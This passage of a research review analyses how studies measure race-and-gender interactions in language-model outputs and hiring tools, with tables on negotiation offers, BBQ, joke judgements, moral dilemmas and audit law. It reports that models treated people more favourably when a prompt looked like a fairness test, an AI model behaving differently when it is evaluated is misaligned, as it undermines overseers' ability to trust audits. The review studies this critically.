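| Security guard | 28,846 | 29,000 | 28,942 | 28,275 | −821 |
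| Software developer | 74,935 | 74,040 | 76,415 | 75,240 | −280 |
| Lawyer | 82,485 | 79,785 | 83,950 | 79,375 | −1,875 |

Black women have the lowest figure in four of the six rows, for different reasons. For the bicycle, subtracting both penalties from the White men's figure would give Black women an offer of minus $59, and multiplying the two ratios would give $31. Their actual offer is $61, so the combined penalty is smaller than either calculation predicts. White men are the outlier, with an offer more than two and a half times that of any other group.

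By contrast, for the security guard, White women and Black men get slightly higher salary offers than White men, and only Black women get lower ones. This is close to the hypothetical model that lowers offers only for Black women, although the difference is only about 2% of the salary. For the software developer, the race and gender effects roughly add, and White women get the lowest offer.

Judging by the published confidence intervals, every interaction in the table except the software developer's is more than three standard errors from zero. Those intervals are probably too narrow, because the 1,000 answers for each group come from only ten names.

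The interactions also did not carry over reliably to the next model, GPT-4o, where they were +$21 for the bicycle, +$1,204 for the car and +$5,765 for the house. The interaction for the house changed sign, and Black men had the lowest offers for both the house and the car.

The overall ranking puts Black women last. It averages standardised results over many prompts, excluding those about sports, so interactions between race and gender that go in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel out. Salinas and colleagues write that looking at the four groups separately is not the same as evaluating intersectionality.

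### When the prompt contains the answer

Adding a relevant number to the prompt usually removed the gaps. When the prompt gave the bicycle's value as $500, GPT-4's average offers for the four groups ranged only from $393 to $396. When the prompt about athletes said that similar players had ranked between 40th and 50th, GPT-4 answered 45th every time.

The chess prompt suggests why this works. It gave the ratings of a player and an opponent, 1800 and 1600, and asked for the player's chance of winning. The average answer was 0.76 for all four groups. The standard chess rating formula also gives 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 0.76, so the ratings were enough to determine the answer without the name.

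Adding a number to a prompt may not reduce disparities if the number doesn't settle the question. In prompts about a city council election, GPT-4 gave White and Black candidates the same average chance of winning, 43%, when it knew nothing else about them. Describing the candidate's background made no difference, but when the prompt also said that the candidate had raised $300,000, the averages were 52% for White candidates and 45% for Black candidates. GPT-4 had to judge how the money affected the candidate's chances, and it apparently judged differently depending on the name.

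Descriptions without a number had mixed effects. For the house, details such as the size and the city removed most of the interaction. They also reversed the gender gap, so that women got higher offers, and created a racial gap in favour of White names. Some GPT-4 answers included the explicit assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

### How agentic a letter sounds

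Wan and Chang put both a name and a demographic label in their prompts, such as a request for a reference letter for a named 30-year-old Black female chef. They score each text by subtracting the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. ChatGPT's letters average 19.8 for White men, 10.2 for White women, 13.5 for Black men and 4.7 for Black women. If the effects of race and gender simply added, the average for Black women would be 4.0. The letters for Black women are the least agentic, but there is almost no interaction between race and gender.

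Yet Wan and Chang report an "intersectional bias" of 32 for these letters. This figure is the variance of the scores across eight groups (four races and two genders), so it also includes the plain gaps between men and women and between races. It can be split into parts using the eight published means:

| Source of the variance | Share for ChatGPT's letters | Share for Llama 3's professor reviews |
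|---|---|---|
| Gender | 81% | 31% |
| Race | 19% | 59% |
| Interaction | 0.1% | 10% |

In the letters, a measure called intersectional bias consists almost entirely of the separate effects of race and gender. The interaction between them is larger in Llama 3's reviews, mostly because the gender gap is much wider for Asian professors than for other professors.

The audit covers three models and three kinds of text, nine combinations in all. Among Black and White people, Black women have the lowest mean score in all nine. But the gender gap is smaller among Black people than among White people in six of them, so Black women usually score below White men by less than the sum of the gaps for Black men and White women. Wan and Chang give no standard errors for these means, so some of the differences between the gender gaps may be noise.

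They then added a sentence telling the models to display no bias across gender or race. The table shows the effect on ChatGPT's biographies.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| White men | −12.3 | −20.9 |
| White women | −20.5 | −22.0 |
| Black men | −25.5 | −17.5 |
| Black women | −28.9 | −36.1 |
| Gender gap, White people | −8.2 | −1.2 |
| Gender gap, Black people | −3.4 | −18.7 |
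| Interaction | +4.8 | −17.5 |

The instruction almost closed the gender gap among White people but made it more than five times as wide among Black people. The score for Black women, already the lowest, fell 7 points. Yet the three summary scores, for which lower is better, all improved. The gender score fell from 38 to 30, the race score from 48 to 14 and even the intersectional score from 66 to 46, so a developer who checked only these scores would have concluded that the instruction worked.

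### Explanations for students

Schools and students use language models to explain mathematics and science, and the explanations may vary with the details given about the student. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with descriptions of imaginary students. The American profiles combined race and gender with income, disability, location and the type of school and college. The models either chose among explanations at five levels of difficulty or wrote their own.

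The team scored the written explanations with readability formulas, which estimate the school grade a reader needs to have reached. One of them, Flesch–Kincaid, is

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

These formulas measure word and sentence length, not whether an explanation is correct or clear. Gupta and colleagues object that an explanation's difficulty should depend on what students know, not on who they are. They don't assume that a simpler explanation is worse.

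One paper reports a gap of up to 2.55 grade levels between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles. Measured by Flesch–Kincaid alone, that gap would mean sentences about six or seven words longer, if the words had the same average number of syllables. The paper describes the result as non-additive compounding, but the size of the gap can't establish that, because the profiles differ in many attributes at once.

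The gap also doesn't show how much race and gender contribute. Income had the most consistent effect. It was significant for every model in both the Indian and the American profiles, and ranged from 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations.

One of the measures that Weissburg, Anand and colleagues used on nine models in *LLMs are Biased Teachers* is the *maximum difference bias*, the gap between the highest and lowest groups. It needs no reference category, but it tends to grow with the number of groups even if the model treats them all alike. If the true means are equal, the expected gap is 2.3 standard errors with five groups and 3.5 with 15.

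Splitting a sample into smaller groups increases the differences that arise between them by chance. Gupta and colleagues sampled 100 American profiles across five races and three genders, an average of 20 profiles per race but fewer than 7 per combination of race and gender. Each combined group's standard error is therefore about √3 times as large. By chance alone, the maximum difference between the 15 combined groups would be about 2.6 times the maximum difference between the five races, so a larger maximum difference between the combined groups is not enough to show that race and gender compound.

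### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies are now several generations old. The newest is GPT-OSS 20B, a 2025 model that Gupta and colleagues included. Even recent work on generated text often uses older models. Education Week (2026) describes a study by Tan and Phalen, who had four models give feedback on 600 essays by eighth graders. They chose GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models because educational tools commonly run on them.

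The negotiation prompts would make it easy to test newer models for interactions, because Salinas and colleagues have published their code and the answers are numbers. The change of direction between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is a reason to calculate the interaction separately for each model and each prompt.

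## Question-answering benchmarks and tests of judgement

In 2022 Parrish and colleagues released BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, to test whether models rely on stereotypes when answering questions about people. The answer choices for each question are two people and an option such as "can't answer". In one item, a Black man walks up to the narrator, a White woman follows about five minutes later, and the question is who was trying to buy drugs. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the right answer is "can't answer". The clear version adds that the man was lost and the woman wanted to buy pot, so the right answer is the woman.

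BBQ has 15,960 questions that combine race and gender. In about two-thirds of them, the two people differ in only one attribute, as with two women of different races or a man and a woman of the same race. Such pairs make it possible to measure an interaction, because they show the race gap separately for women and for men.

*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) describes Parrish and colleagues' BBQ findings on intersections as generally inconsistent, with no clear overall pattern for race and gender. BBQ covers many stereotypes, so interactions that run in opposite directions on different questions can cancel in the average, as they could in GPT-4's negotiation advice. The result is therefore evidence against a single interaction across all the questions, but not against interactions on particular ones.

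### Keeping only pairs that differ in both attributes

Boufaied and colleagues tested six newer models on the 5,232 race-and-gender questions in which the two people differ in both attributes. To focus on intersections, they dropped the questions in which the two people share a race or gender, but those questions show an interaction most directly. If there were only two races, Black and White, the remaining questions would compare Black women with White men or White women with Black men, and neither comparison could reveal an interaction. BBQ has more than two races, so a researcher could still find an interaction indirectly, for instance by comparing how Black women and White women each fare against Asian men. However, the published results don't include figures for individual groups.

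| | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ambiguous questions | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy, clear questions | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy when the clear answer contradicts a stereotype | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Bias score, clear questions | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

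Among answers that name a person, the bias score is twice the share that match the stereotype, minus 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, and Boufaied and colleagues interpret the high values as a strong tendency towards stereotyped answers. They report that five of the six models were more accurate when the right answer contradicted a stereotype.

The last two rows of the table are identical, although they report different measures, and those measures have different values on BBQ's questions about race and social class. One row was probably copied from the other by mistake, so the finding about accuracy needs checking.

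Whichever row is correct, the high bias scores are weak evidence of bias. If the bias scores are correct, 98.5% of the people that Gemini 2.0 Flash named fitted the stereotype. It also answered 93% of the questions correctly, so the correct answer must fit the stereotype in at least 91.5% of them. If the accuracy row is correct, Llama 3's accuracy was 0.74 both overall and on questions with a stereotyped answer, but 0.57 on the others, so the others can be only a few per cent of the total. On a set like this, a model that answered every question correctly would have a bias score above 0.8.

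The two measures of gaps between groups have problems too. One takes each group's difference from the overall rate of favourable answers, multiplies it by the group's share of the questions, and reports the largest result. BBQ uses 15 labels for race or ethnicity, which make up to 30 groups when combined with two genders. With 30 equally large groups, a rate 60 percentage points below average would give a value of only 0.6 / 30 = 0.02. The highest value for any of the six models is also 0.02, so values near zero don't show that the groups fared alike.

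The other measure is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' rates of favourable answers, meaning answers that contradict the stereotype. On the clear questions it is 2.37 for Llama 3, a ratio of almost 11 to 1, and infinite for the other five models because at least one group received no favourable answers. However, most correct answers fit the stereotype, so an accurate model gives few favourable answers and can easily give some groups none.

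The team also ran 448 questions, half about race and gender and half about race and social class, 20 times on each model. Llama 3 gave its most common answer 73% of the time on average, and the other models 97% or more. Gemma 3 was the most consistent, at 99.7%, but only 88% of its answers were correct, so it often repeated the same mistake.

A further count flagged a question if any of the 20 answers was wrong and matched the stereotype. For Llama 3, this flagged all 112 ambiguous questions with a negative wording, such as who stole something. A model that guessed evenly would get much the same result. If it declined to answer 24% of the time and otherwise picked either person equally often, it would choose the stereotyped person at least once in 20 runs on more than 99.9% of questions. Llama 3's guesses on the ambiguous race-and-gender questions were close to even, with about 51% matching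 the stereotype.

### Aggravation and masking

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, add attributes to existing test questions, many from BBQ. A question about a man and a woman might become one about an Asian man and an Asian woman, with the same correct answer. They tested ten models on the resulting benchmark, ComFair, which has 479,066 altered cases.

They call it *aggravation* when a model answers the original correctly and the altered version wrongly. They call the opposite change *masking*, because the improvement could hide a failure on the original. The table shows how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised whether a text about gender contains a stereotype. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed stereotypes and false alarms.

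| Word added | F1 before | F1 after | Aggravation | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.471 | 0.641 | 33.6% | 43.7% |
| White | 0.471 | 0.353 | 43.6% | 14.8% |

The two rates have different denominators. Aggravation is a share of the answers that were originally correct, and masking is a share of those that were originally wrong. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, 10% aggravation and 40% masking each change eight answers, and its accuracy stays the same.

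ComFair compares a question that states a race with one that states none. It does not compare gender gaps between races, so neither rate measures an interaction. It also counts right and wrong answers without separating errors that favour men from those that favour women.

Purely additive effects can also change answers, by pushing a text just over the model's threshold for calling it biased. When the model chooses between people, the added racial term appears in both options, so a fixed effect of race cancels between the man and the woman. It doesn't cancel against "cannot answer", so a model that answers more cautiously when race is mentioned could switch to that option. A switch from the woman to the man would be better evidence that the gender gap depends on race, but the aggravation rate counts both switches equally.

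A rate of zero can also mislead if a model gives nearly every text the same answer. Qwen3-8B changed none of its answers when "Black" or "White" was added to the gender texts, and its F1 stayed at 0.891. A model that called every text biased would score about 0.89 if 80% of the texts were biased (2 × 0.8 / 1.8). DeepSeek-V3.2's chat version also scored 0.891 with either word, so both models were probably giving the same answer almost every time.

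To check whether any added word would have had the same effect, Zhang and colleagues inserted "standing" instead of a race. In the task of choosing the less biased option, "standing" lowered the average F1 of five models by 0.008, while "Black" raised it by 0.102. The check seems to have used different questions from the main results. In the check, "Black" raised GPT-5-mini's score by 0.201, which would be impossible on the main questions, where its score was already 0.988.

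### Who is telling the joke

*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested how models judge the intent behind a joke. The prompt stated who was speaking and who was listening, and the model had to call the intent benign, malicious or uncertain. In the part that combined race and gender, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged 100 jokes that mentioned no identity.

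Claude judged White speakers malicious more often than Black speakers, by 18.0 percentage points among men and 11.3 among women. The difference between these gaps, 6.7 points, is the interaction. On average, Claude judged men malicious 5.0 points more often than women. If the groups are the same size, these figures imply a gender gap of about 8.4 points among White speakers and 1.7 among Black speakers.

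| Speaker | Rate of malicious judgements, minus the rate for Black women |
|---|---|
| Black women | 0 |
| Black men | +1.7 |
| White women | +11.3 |
| White men | +19.7 |

Adding the separate effects of race and gender would put the rate at which White men are judged malicious 13.0 points above that of Black women. White men's actual rate is 6.7 points higher than this prediction, so Kim and colleagues write that being male amplifies the racial bias. With White men as the reference category, the same data have Black women judged malicious 6.7 points more often than the separate effects predict, although their rate is still the lowest of the four groups.

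The paper calls the interaction significant but doesn't report a test of it. Each group of speakers has 300 combinations of joke and listener. If these were independent, the standard error of the interaction could be as large as 5.8 points, and an interaction of 6.7 points would not be significant. All the speakers told the same jokes, which probably makes the true standard error smaller. For GPT-4o, Kim and colleagues describe the effects of race and gender as nearly additive.

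The choice of listeners affects the race gap more than the interaction. No speaker addressed someone of the same race and gender, so two-thirds of White speakers' listeners were Black, compared with one-third of Black speakers' listeners. If Claude considered any joke told to a Black person more malicious, it would judge White speakers more harshly for that reason alone. This would widen the race gap equally among men and women, leaving the interaction unchanged. The listeners would distort the interaction only if their own race and gender interacted.

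A separate experiment in the paper, on wealth and gender, shows how easily a ranking can be mistaken for an interaction. Claude generally judged men more harshly than women, but it judged wealthy women joking with poor men more harshly than poor men joking with wealthy women. Kim and colleagues call this non-additive, although two additive effects could equally produce it if wealth has a larger effect than gender.

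### Identity stated or hidden in a puzzle

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, asked models to choose between two options in each of 100 everyday moral dilemmas, where one option was better for a person in the story. The models chose first with no information about that person's identity, then again with the person's race and gender either stated or hidden in a logic puzzle, with clues such as "Exactly 2 people are Asian."

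Each group's score is how often stating the identity changed an unfavourable decision to a favourable one, minus how often it did the reverse, with both expressed as rates. Zero means that the two rates are equal, so the reference category is a person with no stated identity. The table shows the scores, in percentage points, for five of the models when race and gender were stated.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 | Qwen3 235B |
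|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | −4.0 | −9.3 | +9.4 | +10.0 | +5.2 |
| White women | −5.9 | −10.1 | −3.4 | +9.4 | +8.9 |
| Black men | +3.0 | −3.7 | −4.2 | +17.0 | −2.2 |
| Black women | +7.2 | +7.7 | +13.4 | −3.9 | +1.5 |
| Interaction | +6.1 | +12.2 | +30.4 | −20.3 | 0.0 |

White women come last for Claude and GPT-4o, Black men for Gemini and Qwen, and Black women for Grok. The interactions differ just as much between models, but the estimates are noisy. The largest of the 13, Gemini's 30.4 points, has a standard error of about 16, estimated from the published uncertainty for each race. The average across the 13 models is +2.8, with a standard error of 3.6, so there is no sign of a common direction in this experiment.

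Hiding the person's identity in a puzzle made decisions less favourable to every group on average. The rate of changes against the person rose by 4.4 points, while the rate of changes in their favour rose by 0.9. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that models behave more fairly when a prompt looks like a fairness test. The models usually solved the puzzles, so failing to identify the group doesn't explain the shift. But a puzzle also makes the task harder, and a control experiment suggested that this caused most of the shift in smaller open models. In the leading models, the results suggested that the missing label was the cause.

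A shift against every group isn't the same as a wider gap between groups. Women's average lead over men was 2.3 points with stated identity and 1.8 with hidden identity. White people's lead over Black people went from 0.9 to 1.3, and their lead over Hispanic people from 2.9 to 5.0. Individual models changed more:

| Model | Women minus men, stated | Women minus men, hidden | Black minus White, stated | Black minus White, hidden |
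|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.4 | +3.3 | +4.3 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | +3.0 | +9.6 | +9.6 | +10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +4.9 | +5.2 | +2.2 | −4.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | −6.0 | +9.7 | +0.2 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | +1.7 | +4.9 | −7.0 | −3.5 |

Grok favoured men when the prompt stated gender and women when it was hidden. Even this 15.7-point change is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, so it could be due to chance. The averages over all the models are more reliable than any single model's result.

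### From test answers to decisions

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered at least 99% of BBQ's ambiguous race-and-gender questions correctly. Yet all three favoured Black candidates in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment once the prompt described the employer. A good score on BBQ therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment in hiring. BBQ lets a model decline to choose between two people, while the hiring prompt required a decision on each candidate. BBQ also tests for familiar stereotypes, and a preference for Black candidates may not come from one.

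A test is more informative about decisions it closely resembles. BBQ's clear questions resemble asking a model who did what in a case file, where a wrong answer could directly harm someone. The joke experiment resembles content moderation, where a model might decide whether a message is abusive. But a moderation system would rarely receive a sentence stating both people's race and gender, and would have to infer them from names, photographs or earlier messages. Shafiei and colleagues tried first names in place of puzzles, and the shift went in the same direction for most models. They leave open whether the shift would also appear when a model infers identity from dialect or a long conversation.

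## Hiring systems in use and the comparison groups set by law

American employment law has its own reference category, and it can change from one job to the next. Regulators divide each group's selection rate by the rate of whichever group the employer selects most often. The result is the group's *impact ratio*. Under the *four-fifths guideline*, a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation. The gap must also be statistically significant, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, explain. They use this test:

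z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The gap is significant if z is at least 1.96. If an employer selects 60% of one group and 40% of another, the impact ratio is 0.67. For these rates, z is 2.8 with 100 applicants in each group but 1.4 with 25 in each.

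GPT-3.5's résumé scores would easily meet the guideline. At the cutoff of 80, Black women passed most often and Black men least often, giving Black men an impact ratio of 0.91. An experiment with enough résumés can detect a gap with high confidence even if the gap is too small to concern a regulator.

Failing the guideline can start an investigation and serve as evidence, but it isn't illegal in itself, and the employer may have a legitimate business reason for the practice. The guideline rests on a doctrine that covers practices with unequal results, even unintended ones, and the federal government has begun to question that doctrine. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2025 executive order on the subject and say its effect on policy is still unclear.

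### Passing by race and by gender

The result of the four-fifths calculation depends on whether an auditor combines race and gender. The table shows two invented tools, each with equal numbers of applicants from the four groups.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| White men selected | 60% | 60% |
| White women selected | 40% | 50% |
| Black men selected | 40% | 50% |
| Black women selected | 60% | 40% |
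| Impact ratio by gender alone | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Impact ratio by race alone | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Lowest impact ratio for combined groups | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Interaction, percentage points | +40 | 0 |

Tool A selects half of the women, half of the men, half of the Black applicants and half of the White applicants, so its selection-rate ratios are 1.00 for both sex and race. Disparities appear only when race and sex are combined. *DeGraffenreid* barred combined claims, so under its rule the Black men whom Tool A rejected could have cited only those two ratios.

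Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a more extreme version, in which a model accepts every Black man and every White woman and nobody else. Its acceptance rate is 50% for each race and each gender, but the impact ratio for the other two groups is zero. They call this *fairness gerrymandering*. With only race and gender, an auditor can detect it by checking every combination. With many attributes, there are far more combinations, and they prove that finding the worst-treated group can be computationally intractable, although ordinary machine-learning methods often find it in practice.

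Tool B also passes both single-attribute checks and fails the combined one, but race and gender don't interact in it. It fails because the race gap and the gender gap, each small enough to pass, add up to a gap that is too large. A low combined ratio is therefore a good reason to investigate a tool, but it isn't evidence of an interaction.

### Should the measure separate the two?

Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, think this distinction matters legally. They define *multiple discrimination* as separate race and gender effects that add, and *intersectional discrimination* as an interaction with no average effect of either attribute. They call the combination of the two *compounded discrimination*. Tool B is a case of multiple discrimination, and Tool A is a case of intersectional discrimination.

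Kanubala and Valera generated five sets of 10,000 invented loan applicants that differed in the bias built into them, and applied several published fairness measures, including 1 minus the lowest impact ratio. On the loan decisions themselves, the measures stayed near zero when there was no bias. They rose with both additive bias and interactions, and were higher for the additive dataset than for the interaction dataset. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the measures respond mainly to additive bias and may understate the harm that intersectionality theory describes.

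The ranking of those two datasets is weak evidence for that. The size of each measure depends on how much bias the researchers put in. They used coefficients of 0.85 and 0.90 for the additive effects and 2.00 for the interaction, with no common scale for judging whether the two amounts of bias are equal. Their interaction dataset also doesn't quite fit their definition. They coded race and gender as 0 or 1, so the product term affects only Black women, which also shifts the averages for all women and all Black applicants, as in the imaginary model that marks down only Black women.

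Their more basic criticism holds regardless. Tools A and B have the same lowest ratio for different reasons, and an employer would need to know which reason applied to each tool in order to fix it. Addis is one way to separate the two reasons. Rahul and colleagues cite the paper as one of the two closest to their own critique.

But there is a good case for keeping the impact ratio as the first check. Black women lose as many jobs under Tool B as Black men do under Tool A, yet Tool B would pass a test for interactions alone. Kanubala and Valera leave open whether a fairness measure should cover every gap between groups or only the interaction. An auditor can report both, since both can be calculated from the same four selection rates.

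### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates to get an independent bias audit. According to Fortune (2026), it was the first law aimed directly at algorithmic hiring. The audit must include impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so an audit of Tool A would have to publish the 0.67 ratio.

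Pooling data can still hide a disparity between combined race and gender groups. The city's guidance describes a vendor giving an auditor data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues read its example calculation as merging all of that data. Suppose Tool A screens for one job, and a second job with the same number of applicants has the opposite pattern, selecting White women and Black men at 60% and the other two groups at 40%. When the data are merged, all four groups have a selection rate of 50% and every combined ratio is 1.00, although the lowest ratio in each job is 0.67.

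The law has also had less effect than one would expect from its text. Bommasani and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that employers have discretion in deciding whether the law covers them, so a missing audit doesn't necessarily mean a violation.

The city's rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio for a category with less than 2% of the data, as long as the published summary gives the category's size and selection rate. This is a strange way to deal with statistical noise, which depends on the number of people in a category and not on their share of the data. In a pool of a million applications, the exemption could cover a category of almost 20,000 people, which is plenty for a reliable ratio, but it wouldn't cover a category of 20 people in a pool of 200, which is far too few.

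### Groups too small to test

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, make a similar objection to the method of Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. If Black women are 2% of applicants and their selection rate is 20 percentage points below average, the weighted gap is 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, so the tool passes with a tolerance of 0.01. At that tolerance, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population would have no protection, since even the largest possible gap would pass.

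The weighting can also make a model look fairer when there is little data on a group. If a model is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of the data, the group's weighted gap is 0.007. If someone collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.14, and the same model goes from passing to failing.

Kearns and colleagues use the weighting because nobody can estimate rates reliably for very small groups. They also argue that no imperfect model can be fair to every conceivable group, because it is unfair to the group made up of the people it gets wrong. This is a good argument against unlimited searching, but it applies less to Black women, a group an auditor can name in advance.

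Himmelreich and colleagues propose using the uncertainty directly. For a group of n people with an observed rate m, they calculate the range

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

and compare it with a minimum acceptable rate. The "optimist" presumes that the model is fair and fails it only if the whole range is below the minimum. The "pessimist" presumes the opposite and passes it only if the whole range is above. They illustrate this with accuracy, but it works for selection rates too. If the most-selected group has a rate of 60%, known exactly, the four-fifths minimum is 48%.

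| Applicants in the group | Selected | Range | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 28.6–51.4% | pass | fail |
| 500 | 40% | 36.4–43.6% | fail | fail |
| 50 | 55% | 43.5–66.5% | pass | fail |
| 500 | 55% | 51.4–58.6% | pass | pass |

With 50 applicants, the verdict depends entirely on the starting presumption. American practice resembles the optimist's, since a gap that isn't significant doesn't count.

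The optimist's test also has an incentive problem, because a tool is less likely to fail it when there are fewer records. Himmelreich and colleagues checked this by training models on growing portions of standard datasets, and found that the optimist's score tended to rise with more data. This finding is somewhat reassuring about developers, whose models improve as they add training data, but less so about employers deciding whether to ask applicants for their race and gender, since asking doesn't improve the tool.

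### Four million applications through one vendor

The best evidence on a system in use comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained 4.2 million applications submitted to 156 employers through the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. A statistical model, not a language model, compares their play with that of the employer's current staff and either recommends them or doesn't.

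Across all applications, the tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 0.90 of the highest, so the vendor passes. But the guideline applies to each job separately, and when the researchers tested it that way, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, describes the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but the paper reports them as shares of applications.

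The researchers crossed race with gender in an appendix. In the table, a position "fails" if the group's ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is significant after correction for testing many positions.

| | Recommended overall | Average impact ratio | Positions that fail | Group's applications sent to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 58.3% | 0.922 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| White women | 58.2% | 0.908 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
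| Hispanic men | 56.8% | 0.874 | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| Hispanic women | 56.7% | 0.857 | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Asian men | 54.1% | 0.833 | 5.2% | 19.5% |
| Asian women | 51.9% | 0.808 | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 0.808 | 9.7% | 35.4% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 0.803 | 8.5% | 43.8% |

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the racial disparities look similar for men and women. They don't test for an interaction, but the first column allows a rough estimate. The gender gap is +1.0 points among Black applicants and −0.1 among White applicants, for an interaction of +1.1. For Asian applicants it is −2.1. These are small next to the racial gaps. They could also come from men and women applying for different positions, which can't happen in a paired audit. Opposite interactions in different positions could also cancel out.

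In the last column, about 60,000 applications from Black men and women went to positions that failed for their combined race and gender group, compared with 40,000 when the researchers looked at race alone. Part of this apparent increase in discrimination probably comes from having eight groups instead of four, because the benchmark is the highest group's rate, which tends to be higher with more groups, partly by luck. Even White applicants' average ratio falls, from 0.962 to 0.922 for men and 0.908 for women.

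If the true rates are all equal and the groups are the same size, the gap between the highest and lowest group still reaches a z of 1.96 by chance about a fifth of the time with four groups, and about half the time with eight. The researchers corrected for the number of positions, but not for choosing the benchmark after seeing the rates. But that choice can't explain the racial pattern, because it would also affect White applicants, and hardly any positions fail for them.

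### When people make the final choice

Most employers say that a person reviews applicants before the company rejects them, so the outcome also depends on how reviewers use the system's recommendation. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this at the University of Washington with 528 people recruited online. Each participant was given a job description and four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two candidates were White men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one was plainly unqualified.

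Participants first chose without help and then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had made up. Some favoured neither race, some recommended only one race, and some were moderately biased, mostly at levels taken from real embedding models. After exclusions, 1,526 choices remained.

Everyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose three of the other four, so the results can be converted into impact ratios. The table shows these ratios for high-status jobs.

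| Recommendations | Chose more White than non-White men | Impact ratio of the less-selected group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.99 |
| Neutral | 49% | 0.98 |
| Moderately favour White men | 75% | 0.71 |
| Only White men | 90% | 0.58 |
| Moderately favour non-White men | 25% | 0.71 |
| Only non-White men | 9% | 0.57 |

Participants showed almost no racial preference on these jobs when they chose without advice, but after they saw moderately biased advice, their choices would have failed the four-fifths guideline. They resisted only the most extreme recommendations, and only slightly. Even participants who called the advice poor followed it to some extent. Human review therefore seems to be a weak safeguard, at least when the reviewers are online participants working quickly with little at stake.

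All the candidates were men, so the experiment can't show whether gender matters. Wilson and colleagues chose this design because earlier work had found larger disparities by race than by gender in AI résumé screening. But a small average gender gap doesn't mean the racial gap is the same for men and women, and Wilson and Caliskan's earlier audit found that it differed. The bias levels in the experiment may therefore be wrong for women, and reviewers might also defer more or less when the candidates are women.

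### The missing outcome data

Paired audits test language models on invented applicants, while the pymetrics records cover real applicants but come from a different kind of tool. There are no public data on outcomes by race and gender from language models used in hiring. To provide them, an employer or vendor would have to release, for each position, how many people in each combined group applied, how many the model recommended and how many the employer then interviewed or hired. Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, and they worry that findings like theirs will discourage companies from sharing data voluntarily.

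About 60% of the pymetrics applicants have no recorded race, and 52% have no recorded gender. Black women who stated both sent about 68,000 applications, or 1.6% of the total. If applications with no stated race count as part of the data, New York's exemption for groups below 2% would let an auditor leave out the ratio for Black women.

The average position received about 2,400 applications, including roughly 39 from Black women, 49 from Black men, 137 from White women and 224 from White men if the mix of applicants was the same. If the tool recommends about 55% of people, the interaction for one position has a standard error of 12 percentage points, so only a very large interaction would be detectable. An auditor could calculate the interaction separately for each position and then average the results, which over 600 similar positions would reduce the standard error to about half a percentage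 point. Unlike merging the applicants, this keeps the tool's behaviour separate from differences in who applies where. The auditor would also have to check how much the interactions vary between positions, because an average near zero could still include positions where the tool behaves like Tool A.
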